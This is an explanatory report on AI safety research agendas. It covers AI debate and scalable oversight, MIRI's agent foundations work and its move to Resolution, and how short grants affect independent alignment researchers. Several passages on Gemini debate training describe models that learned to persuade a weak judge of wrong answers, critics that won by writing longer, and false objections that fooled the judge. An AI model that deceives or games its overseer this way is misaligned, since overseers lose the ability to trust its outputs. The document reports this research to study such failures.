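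If all ten of Alice's subclaims are true and Bob still insists that one is false, she gains only 0.1, and with 1,000 subclaims she would gain 0.001. The researchers therefore also require an honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000.

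A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. An honest Alice can then expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels of splitting, which is 1/256 for three levels. Without stability, Bob can still beat a false argument, but a correct one may also lose.

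This covers arguments robust enough to survive a few mistakes, one of the cases Barnes and Christiano considered hopeful in 2020. But many of the honest physics arguments in their trials were long chains in which a single error could change the answer. Those remain a problem unless someone finds a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Irving said in 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

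The first version of the proof also contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the others), and with that definition the main theorem didn't hold. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who work at universities in California and Texas, found the error and corrected the definition. The version dated July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

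### Debate after Irving left the institute

Irving left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 and started work there the following April. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalled expecting to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. He came to think he had been wrong, because independent groups could do far more research than he had assumed. In May 2026 he announced that he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to return to the San Francisco area and start a nonprofit while continuing to advise the institute.

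The nonprofit launched as Sequent and is now called Resolution. Its founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team, and several people from Timaeus, which studies how networks learn. They aimed to raise $100–150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's research includes debate, learning theory and the study of models' personalities. Its main visible output on debate so far is the corrected proof, though Irving did his share of that paper while still at the institute.

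Google DeepMind has gone further with experiments. Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini model to play both sides of a short debate about mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution and then a critique of it, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the answer was correct. In a comparison run without the critique, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critique, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model maintained its accuracy.

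The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. But the researchers had to limit Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Wells and colleagues used a similar set-up and also saw accuracy rise, but their critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

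Studies of debate without such training disagree about whether it helps weak judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a benefit, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a benefit only for people. Elasky and colleagues may have found part of the reason. In their tests, debate helped only when the critic was already better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

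Theorists have also started to drop the assumption that one debater is honest. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model and a checker that can return the model to an earlier saved state. The checker asks the model about different parts of its calculation, rewinding it each time so that it can't adapt one answer to the others. The rules of the OpenAI trials used saved copies for a similar purpose.

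The method works for calculations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgments in them change. If a false result requires 5% of the judgments to be wrong, checking 60 at random misses all the errors less than 5% of the time. In a test that reused the digit-recognition task from 2018, the checker consulted the judge about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times for a direct calculation. Requiring this stability again excludes long arguments that a single error can overturn.

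### How far the agenda depended on Irving

Many groups have worked on debate without Irving:

- *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled the conditions under which honesty wins, a year after the original proposal. Vojtěch Kovařík separately used debate to train an image classifier.
- Barnes and Christiano ran the human trials and identified the main obstacle, with Irving commenting on drafts.
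- Sam Bowman, in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a programme of AI debates moderated by people, which a collaborator at Anthropic had helped to work out.
- Parrish, Michael, Khan, Arnesen and their colleagues ran most of the early experiments with human and language-model debaters.
- Kenton's team at Google DeepMind continued after Irving left the company.
- Guan, Kalai and colleagues, mostly at MIT, developed the method based on rewinding, following earlier work by Chen, Kalai and Xi.

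The experiments would probably have continued without Irving, but the theory of obfuscated arguments depended on fewer people. Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras wrote both protocols that dealt with the problem, and Brown-Cohen was first author of the 2025 paper. Brown-Cohen stayed at Google DeepMind when Irving left and worked on the 2026 training experiments, so the company kept someone who knew the theory. Until outsiders joined in 2026, losing either Irving or Brown-Cohen might have stalled the theoretical work.

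Doubly-efficient debate came about three years after the 2020 report, prover-estimator debate after about five, and the corrected theorem after nearly six. Not all of that time was lost, since researchers ran several rounds of experiments and language models became good enough to take part. Irving had raised the general problem before Barnes and Christiano's report, but he said he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years before the 2026 interview. If OpenAI had kept the whole team together, the answer might have come sooner, but probably not within a year or two.

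## MIRI's agent foundations programme after the institute changed strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024. Nobody had refuted the team's results, but MIRI's leaders no longer expected this kind of research to succeed before AI became dangerous. Irving could continue his work on debate after leaving OpenAI because other employers wanted it, but the MIRI team had no such employer when it left. Two years later, three of its researchers were together again at Resolution, the non-profit that Irving helped to found.

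### Agents that are part of the world

Agent foundations is the search for a mathematical theory of reasoning and choice that fits real AI systems. A real system is smaller than the world it has to model, runs on hardware that it or somebody else can alter, and has limited time to think. Textbook theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its world, like a chess player looking at a board, with a complete model of that world and knowledge of everything its beliefs imply.

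In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that people who build AI, unlike most engineers, can't reason precisely about situations they haven't seen. The hope is that a better theory would let them ask precise questions about how a system will behave after it has learned a great deal, changed itself and dealt with other agents.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory requires any statement that follows from the axioms to have probability 1, even if the shortest proof would take a thousand years to find. A mathematician who calls an unproved conjecture 90% likely is breaking the theory's rules. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard that a reasoner could meet without having worked out everything that follows from the axioms.

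"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in various mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes proofs, which rule out some combinations of true and false statements.

A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some combination of true and false statements that hasn't been ruled out yet. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

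Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at $0.30 and its negation at $0.50. A trader buys one share of each for $0.80. Exactly one of them is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.20 without risk. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this every day and gain $0.20 × n after n days. The logical induction criterion rules out such unlimited gains, so a logical inductor's prices for a statement and its negation must approach a total of $1. CCS wrote this rule into its loss instead.

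Other traders exploit subtler mistakes. Suppose a theorem prover eventually proves every statement in an endless sequence, but each is priced at $0.50. A trader that detects the pattern can buy them all and double its money. To avoid this, a logical inductor has to learn the pattern and raise its prices before the proofs arrive. If no efficient program can predict some very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near $0.10.

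Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing one. Their algorithm goes through all the efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the traders together would gain almost nothing. It is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so the prices could be badly wrong for a very long time.

Researchers could extend the result by finding a faster version, proving limits on how long the mistakes last, or adapting the criterion to an agent that has to act. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer tried the last of these in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). The first survey put logical inductors in its Graveyard that same year. The main proof was finished by then, but people were still building on it.

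### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, are a way to infer from data which things come before others. The usual tool is a causal diagram, in which a researcher chooses some variables and draws arrows from causes to effects. With only two correlated variables, the diagram can't show which way the arrow should point.

Take a noisy telephone line that carries a single bit, a 0 or a 1, and flips it 10% of the time. The sender chooses 1 in 80% of cases. The four outcomes have these probabilities:

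| | Received 0 | Received 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Sent 1 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Suppose an analyst knows the joint probabilities of the sent bit, X, and the received bit, Y, but doesn't know which bit came first. Garrabrant's method also considers variables built from these two, such as D, which records whether the bits differ. When X is 0, they differ with probability 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. When X is 1, the probability is 0.08/0.80, which is also 0.1, so X and D are independent. Y and D are dependent, because the bits differ about 31% of the time when Y is 0 and about 3% of the time when Y is 1.

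A factorisation describes each outcome as a combination of separate choices, much as 15 can be written as 3 × 5. The outcomes here can be factorised into two choices in three ways: X and Y, Y and D, or X and D. The first two treat correlated variables as separate choices, so only X and D fit the data.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of choices that determines it. X has the history {X}, and Y has the history {X, D} because Y depends on both what the sender chose and whether the line flipped it. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's and is smaller, so the analyst can conclude that X came before Y.

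The method assumes that variables are not independent by coincidence. The analyst could otherwise treat the whole outcome as one choice with four options, which would make the independence of X and D a coincidence.

The original theory covers only finite sets, and a computer can't search through every factorisation of a large one. A set of four outcomes has four factorisations, counting the one with a single factor, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of sixteen has about 182 billion. In December 2024, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and four co-authors developed the theory further in *Factored Space Models*. They wanted to handle cases that causal diagrams handle badly, where some variables are exact functions of others. For example, the position of an object in a picture is a function of the pixels.

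### Why MIRI ended the programme

Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013 but lost that position long before the team left. From 2017 to 2020 the institute concentrated on a different, engineering-heavy research programme. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, judged that this programme had "largely failed". Over the next two years MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan.

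In its January 2024 *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably now take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more capable than some of its staff expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly what people can in every domain.

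The other, more hopeful reason was that politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, and an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI research began to look less remote. The institute still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but rated every other plan it knew of lower.

The update promised continued investment in research, so it didn't settle the team's future. MIRI announced the team's departure in its June 2024 newsletter. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute, but both had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time and had moved on to other priorities. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or acting as its fiscal sponsor while it raised its own money, but decided that "parting ways made the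 most sense". MIRI praised the team's work but didn't explain why it rejected the alternatives.

Lack of money probably didn't force the decision. In its 2024 end-of-year update, MIRI projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. But it was hiring for communication and policy, so keeping the theorists would have meant spending less on work its leaders now thought more promising.

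### From MIRI to Resolution

Demski described the aftermath in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no grant. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he had then applied for grants and jobs. He was going back to research anyway and had opened an account on Patreon, where supporters make regular payments. A commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier to earn a salary.

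Supporters of the team also tried to find it a new home. According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's June newsletter, they set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding for several former MIRI researchers but received only fairly small amounts. The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and it looked as though each would have to apply for funding separately for the time being.

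There seems to be no public account of how Garrabrant and Eisenstat supported themselves between 2024 and 2026. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists MIRI's programme as inactive. It lists Eisenstat under natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, and gives EA Funds as the funder. That entry also includes three other researchers, so the money may not have been for him.

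The research continued through all this. Demski's main subject is tiling agents. An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor might lose the properties that made it safe, and a tiling result gives conditions under which it would choose to keep them. The difficulty is that the agent has to decide whether to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. People face the same problem with advanced AI, so Demski hopes the theory will also help them decide when to trust it. Arb Research counted four outputs on tiling agents in 2025 and named only Demski as working on them.

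In 2026 Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant joined Resolution with Gillen and Kaarel Hänni, a co-author of the Cluster-Norm paper. Gillen lists three current projects. One, on concepts, builds on Condensation, Eisenstat's theory of how a mind might organise what it knows. Another, on trust and legitimacy, continues Demski's work. The third is a search for better foundations for game theory. Neither logical induction nor factored sets has a project of its own, though Gillen names both among the work the team wants to build on.

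The theorists' new employer has far more money than they could have raised alone. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was Resolution's only funder at first, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The announcement doesn't give the theorists' share. Their position is more secure than it was in 2024, but they again depend on the priorities of a larger organisation, which itself depends on one donor.

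### How theory ages

Readers can check the proof in *Logical Induction* today as they could in 2016, because it doesn't depend on any software. Even if everyone had ignored it for ten years, a newcomer could continue the work without repairing anything first. Lucid, by contrast, stopped working with current software when Google changed TensorFlow.

A published proof leaves out most of what its authors learned. It gives the definition that worked but seldom the ones they rejected, so a newcomer who wants to change the rules for traders, for instance, may spend months rediscovering why a simpler rule fails. Programmers have this problem too, but they can run the program and see what breaks.

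MIRI's secrecy made the problem worse. Demski had done some "highly secretive" research there, which left him feeling burned out. Something was supposed to happen if the researchers got a good enough result, but he never found out what. He also thought that working without outside feedback slowed the research considerably, although others at MIRI disagreed. Outsiders can't build on notes they have never seen, so any unpublished results may be harder to recover than an old software library. Demski planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public.

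Theory also needs people who can judge it. Three outsiders found the error in the first version of prover-estimator debate, probably helped by its use of familiar tools from complexity theory. In agent foundations, a proof can be correct but useless because its definitions don't capture what anyone means by trust or agency. Few people can assess this kind of failure, which makes the work hard to explain to a funder. Demski preferred the idea of relying on many small supporters who already valued his research over regularly justifying it in grant applications. If the few experts move to other jobs, there may be nobody left who can evaluate a new result.

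Gillen plans for the team to recruit more experienced researchers first, then interns and junior staff. This should help because the interns and junior staff can learn unwritten knowledge by working beside the people who have it.

### Whether there was still time

Critics in the newsletter's comments found it hard to reconcile the decision with MIRI's new strategy. If governments stopped the development of advanced AI, researchers would need to use the extra time to solve problems. One commenter asked why MIRI would not even act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems it thought people had to solve. Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should first make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people. The commenter replied that these more intelligent people would also benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

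A member of MIRI answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope for agent foundations in particular. The member still considered the programme's existence "net-positive". This reason differs from the argument about time, which applies to all slow research and would be much weaker if MIRI got the long halt it is campaigning for. Doubts about agent foundations would remain even then, but MIRI has published little about them.

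There was also dissent inside MIRI. One dissenter argued in the January update that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term, and wanted MIRI to draw on its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could use, alongside more experiments.

Another argument for continuing the work is that AI might speed it up. One supporter of the team wanted the research to be ready in case there was a period when AI systems could help with alignment but weren't yet too dangerous. Resolution says the best models can now make real progress on theory, and it plans to spend heavily on them. Gillen is less sure how much they will help the team, and worried before joining that research on automation might also make AI more capable. He said that joining did not mean he endorsed everything Resolution does.

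Gillen's view is close to MIRI's. He thinks that his team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical research. He still sees value in "continuing to chip away" at what alignment will eventually require. So MIRI could be right to spend its own money on policy while another funder is right to pay the theorists. One commenter who had drafted an open letter against the closure came to a similar view, concluding that the team would be better off setting its own agenda and raising its own money. The drawback was that the team's new home took about two years to appear.

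### Leaving because the problem looks solvable

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped develop causal scrubbing and ACDC, left his job in AI safety in December 2025 for nearly the opposite reason. He thought the methods already in use would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

Researchers once feared that they would have to teach a machine human values from scratch, by trial and error. He thinks language models gain a fairly good understanding of what people value by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. He also expects developers to get many attempts. Progress has been smooth, models improve slowly during training, and each new one is expensive, so he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If one turns out badly, its developers can correct the next.

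Transformer also quotes Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who shared some of this optimism. Leike expected developers to improve their safeguards step by step, and Greenblatt said that basic methods of supervising models had worked better than he expected. But all three thought the hardest part was still to come, when people have to oversee systems much more intelligent than themselves.

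Learning from mistakes works if people notice and survive them. Through agent foundations, Gillen's team wants to develop a theory for cases where they might not, such as when a system has rewritten itself and behaves well until its situation changes. Someone who expects every serious failure to give a warning first has little reason to fund this work, but others may want the theory even if it is unlikely to be finished in time.

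## How short grants and the gaps between them stop work

After MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, Abram Demski went more than a month without a salary while he applied for grants and jobs. Researchers without an employer can face that wait once or twice a year, because each grant covers a fixed period, and when it ends they need another grant, savings or a job.

### Typical sums and lengths

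For several years the Long-Term Future Fund was a well-known funder that individuals could apply to at any time, without an introduction. Bergal and colleagues report that it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues count another 141 grants worth $5.4 million over the following eleven months. The average grant was about $37,000 in the first period and $38,000 in the second, though these figures include some work on biosecurity and other risks.

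Stipends commonly covered six months or a year, and the fund often offered new grantees about 70% of what it expected them to earn in industry. Logan Smith, the co-author who spotted the mistake in Conjecture's SAE penalty, received $40,000 every six months for two years. Robert Miles, whose video had shown GPT-3's glitch tokens, received $121,575 for a year, including $71,000 for his own pay. Some grants were much smaller. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent graphics chips, which he used to show that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't automatically do so on hard ones.

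Manifund's regrants can be smaller and quicker. Manifund (2025) gives each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000 for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and when necessary the money arrives within a week of the regrantor's recommendation. In October 2023, one regrantor gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness, so he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs.

Fellows at the MATS training programme can apply for an extension, often of about six months, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for some of these. A newcomer can go from the programme to an extension and then to a first independent grant without anyone agreeing to pay for more than six months at a time.

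Before he released SAELens, Joseph Bloom pieced together an income from grants by the Long-Term Future Fund and two Manifund regrantors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also lists $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study", which was almost certainly his, since the title fits his earlier research. The money was to come from a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, which paid in two instalments, with nothing for Bloom in the first. Three funders had to decide separately whether to pay for his research.

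### From one application to the next

A grantee writes a proposal, waits for a decision, does the work and applies again. The grantee usually has to submit the second application before finishing the work, so the funder may have to judge it without results.

Suppose a funding decision takes four months and a researcher applies two months before a six-month grant ends. The researcher has four months of work to describe, but the decision comes two months after the money runs out. Two months in every eight are then unpaid, so a $40,000 grant works out to $5,000 a month instead of about $6,700. Applying two months earlier would close the gap, but the researcher may have nothing to show after only two months of work.

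Suppose also that each renewal succeeds with probability 0.8. Three years of paid work take six half-year grants, so the researcher has to win five renewals in a row after the first grant. One-year grants would require only two renewals.

| Illustration: three years of paid work | Six-month grants | One-year grants |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals needed | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that all of them succeed | 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% | 0.8² = 64% |
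| Unpaid months between grants | 10 | 4 |
| Total time from start to finish | 46 months | 40 months |

To have the same 64% chance on six-month grants, a researcher would need each renewal to succeed about 91% of the time.

If a project has an 80% chance of winning each renewal, its chance of lasting three years is 64% on one-year grants, which need two renewals, and 33% on six-month grants, which need five. This comparison overstates the harm of short grants if projects lose funding because they deserve to stop, since a funder who reviews them twice a year may notice a failing project sooner. If 80% of projects still deserve money after each year, about 89% do after each half-year, and the chance of lasting three years on six-month grants rises to 0.8^2.5, or 57%, which is close to the 64% for one-year grants. So short grants do the most damage when funders turn down good work for reasons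 unrelated to its quality, such as a shortage of cash that month.

The Long-Term Future Fund's published acceptance rates combine renewals with first applications, so they don't show how often renewals were rejected. But applying to continue existing work didn't guarantee funding. In 2024, the fund published fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research.

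A project can also end before the funder answers. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. By the time an approval arrives, the researcher may have committed the next few years to other work. The project then ends even though nobody rejected the idea, and readers of the last paper or post can't tell that work has stopped.

Having to reapply probably also affects what people choose to work on. Someone with four months to produce evidence for the next application has a reason to start a new experiment that might give a striking result. Checking last year's finding on three more models is less likely to impress a reviewer, even if it would be more useful to other researchers. No funder seems to have measured this effect.

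### The funding shocks of 2022 and 2023

The largest interruption came when a funder collapsed for reasons unrelated to the research it supported. The FTX Future Fund, which drew its money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February 2022 and committed more than $100 million within months. That November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. People who had already received money had to consider whether FTX's creditors might claim it back.

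Other funders then had more applicants and less money. At the end of 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar, the lowest rating at which it would make a grant. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. If everyone funded earlier that year had reapplied a few months later with equally good proposals, the fund would have rejected more than a quarter of them, compared with 20% in the illustration.

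Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By 3 July 2023 the fund had slightly under $1 million in reserve, about as much as it had spent each month that spring. Until it could raise more, it put on hold the lowest-rated 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made.

The fund's median response time up to April 2023 was 29 days, much faster than the four months in the illustration. But a median doesn't show how long the slowest decisions took. One person who applied at the end of April reported getting no decision and no reply to two emails over the next four months. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. Another applicant hadn't heard that the fund was putting grants on hold. Applicants who don't know that a decision is on hold can't plan as they could after a rejection, because they can't tell whether to keep working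 or look for a job.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's bar for grants rose several more times and peaked around September 2023. Cadenza Labs' grant for work on CCS ended that month, so the group had to reapply when the bar was near its highest. The fund accepted 19.3% of applications over the eleven months to March 2024, down from 37.4% in the previous period.

The fund recovered partly because Open Philanthropy added two dollars for every dollar other donors gave, up to a limit, which they reached. By spring 2024 the fund's bar for grants was back to about its early 2023 level. A researcher with a two-year grant from spring 2022 could have missed the worst of this period, but anyone on six-month grants had to reapply during it.

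The Long-Term Future Fund, like its grantees, relied on grants from other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for the second half of 2023 includes a recommended $564,000 for it from the main round and up to about $198,000 from Lightspeed Grants. An independent researcher's renewal could thus depend on whether another grantmaker renewed its support for the Long-Term Future Fund.

### AI Safety Camp's appeal

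Programmes that train researchers also depend on successive grants. AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, is a part-time online programme in which newcomers join a project under a research lead, who doesn't need an established reputation. In early 2024 its organisers were running that year's camp without funding and appealed for donations, warning that it might be the last.

Former participants defended the camp. One, a researcher on Apollo's interpretability team, gave €5,000 and wrote that four of the six people then on the team had attended it. A project the donor had begun there was, in effect, continuing at Apollo. The team went on to publish research on parameter decomposition, so the camp may have contributed to work that appeared years later under other organisations' names. We can't tell from attendance alone how much it contributed, since some of these people might have entered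 the field anyway.

Others suspected that funders had a good reason to refuse. They questioned the quality of the camp's papers, and one critic doubted an organiser's ability to recognise good research. The organisers answered that they wanted newcomers to learn by doing and had never aimed to publish in prestigious journals. They had also commissioned Arb Research to evaluate the camp, though both sides recognised that the report was open to doubt because the organisers had paid for it.

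The camp survived and ran again in 2025. Its case for funding is hard to judge from outside because the benefits its organisers claim take several years to appear, while the organisers needed money for the next edition within months.

### Richard Möhn's nine funded months

Very few people explain publicly why they left the field. Richard Möhn, a software developer in southern Japan, did so in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020), which describes his four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the debate proposal, funded nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance, time spent on taxes and savings for periods without income.

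He then applied to two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and both turned him down. AI Safety Camp had accepted him for an in-person edition in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of its teams. He had been preparing for it, but he couldn't find money to live on from March to May. By then he had adapted existing code and run experiments on iterated distillation and amplification to find out what happens when the person overseeing the training makes mistakes. The code is still on GitHub.

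Möhn's own explanation for why the project ended includes more than the lack of a grant. He thought that his results hadn't been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he knew too little mathematics and machine learning. He had switched from one area to another instead of building on what he had done. He lived far from other researchers and didn't want to move, for family reasons. Research also left him "full of doubt" about whether it was useful, whereas with software he knew when it worked.

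The rejections ended the work, but Möhn didn't think the funders had made a mistake. He wrote that he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics, so a longer grant in 2019 might only have postponed the same decision. By his own estimate he knew more than most young alignment researchers about making good software, a skill the field was short of. Four years later TransformerLens needed someone with that skill, but his applications in 2020 were for research, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

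### What happened to QACI

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives $55,000 as the publicly announced funding for QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals) in 2023 and 2024, which is far too low. That figure, with the single output the review lists for 2024, makes QACI look at first like an even clearer case of a project that ran short of money.

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a small European non-profit, to develop QACI, a proposal for giving an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics so that it would not have to interpret human concepts such as "harm". The proposal starts with a real event in which a person receives a question, stored as data, and records an answer after a fixed time. The goal then refers to the answer the person would have recorded if the question had been different. Each answer can be used to pose further questions, so the process could in principle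 continue for as long as it takes to work out what the AI should aim for.

Orthogonal planned to find a goal for an AI and to design an AI that would take in that goal and act on it in the real world. It called QACI its best candidate for the goal. In *Orthogonal*, Leake expected significant progress within months to years and hoped to hire more researchers if the group could afford to.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 table shows that it probably could. Lightspeed Grants recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal, with $438,000 in the first instalment. The remaining $55,000 matches the survey's figure exactly. But Orthogonal also had a speculation grant of $275,000, an advance that some applicants get before a round is finished, and this replaced the second instalment. Orthogonal was therefore meant to get

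$438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000

The survey seems to have listed the one amount that Orthogonal was not supposed to receive separately. Its 2023 edition had included a guess that about three people were working on the agenda. At $80,000 a year each, $713,000 would have paid them for almost three years, before other costs.

The survey still treated QACI as active in 2024. Neither Leake nor Orthogonal seems to have said publicly since then whether or why the work stopped. Given the grant, a lack of money probably doesn't explain why there was only one output in 2024. The researchers may have found the problem harder than they expected, moved to other questions or kept their work private. Leake had said that Orthogonal would be cautious about publishing ideas that could speed up AI development.

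### Why funders keep grants short

Short grants let funders take a chance on people they know little about. Suppose a funder has $960,000, each applicant needs $80,000 a year, and a third of applicants would turn out to be worth supporting for two years. The funder could give two-year grants to six people, of whom two, on average, would be worth the support. Or it could fund twelve people for six months, which costs $480,000, and spend the other half on supporting the best four for another eighteen months. If it can tell which four are best, it supports twice as many good researchers with the same money.

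In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 to get started, and its researchers later joined Resolution, which received a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the regranting programme had cost up to then. This calculation treats later grants like a share price, so it measures how much other funders came to value Timaeus and is little evidence of what the research achieved. Manifund also chose its successes for an appeal to donors, so its list doesn't show how many first grants failed.

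Logan Smith's grants are better evidence, because they paid for follow-up. The Long-Term Future Fund was paying him when he and his colleagues extended Conjecture's work on SAEs from artificial data to real language models, and it paid Hoagy Cunningham for the same research. Zhang counted the SAE research by independents and Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in interpretability in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the independents, arguing that only Anthropic's paper had given others enough evidence to build on. Even if that is right, short grants had kept people working on another team's unfinished result for two years, so short grants don't rule out follow-up.

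Short grants can also prevent money from being wasted. Gabriel Mukobi had $40,680 for nine months of tuition at Stanford, graduated early and didn't need all of it.

These examples support a short first grant, but they are a poor argument for a short fourth one. By the time Smith applied for the last of his four half-year grants, the fund had eighteen months of work to judge him by. In the imaginary funder's case, people who pass the trial face only one renewal because the second grant lasts eighteen months. If they had to reapply every six months, they would face two more decisions, and with an 80% success rate at each, only 64% would finish.

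Six months is sometimes too short to recognise good work, but the argument also assumes it is long enough. A reviewer deciding in March 2023 whether to renew a project like Conjecture's SAE work would have seen inconclusive tests on a real language model and no replication. Reviewers can also wrongly renew a project because of a surprising early result that no one has yet tried to refute.

Every renewal also takes up the funder's time. In the eleven months to March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund received 825 applications, or 75 a month, and most of its managers had other jobs. If some of those applications come from existing grantees, longer grants would leave more time for the rest and might shorten the wait for everyone.

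### Funding in late 2026

Alignment research has more money now than in 2023, but the Long-Term Future Fund is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers have other work they consider more valuable. The fund's outgoing lead also found that unusual grants, including some to individuals, created legal risks and took a disproportionate amount of time. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total.

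The fund will distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme run by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, and his organisation. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The organisers expect to distribute $15–25 million in the first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. They have imported almost all of the fund's pending applications that they had permission to import, so most of those applicants don't have to reapply.

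The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million so far and is looking for more. EA Funds is hiring full-time staff for the fund, which should reduce delays, but hasn't promised any response times yet and expects the first months to be slow.

The largest new programme for academic researchers was the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute announced £27 million for the project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and invited 101 full proposals. The 60 funded projects get an average of about £450,000, many times the size of a typical Long-Term Future Fund grant. Some also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

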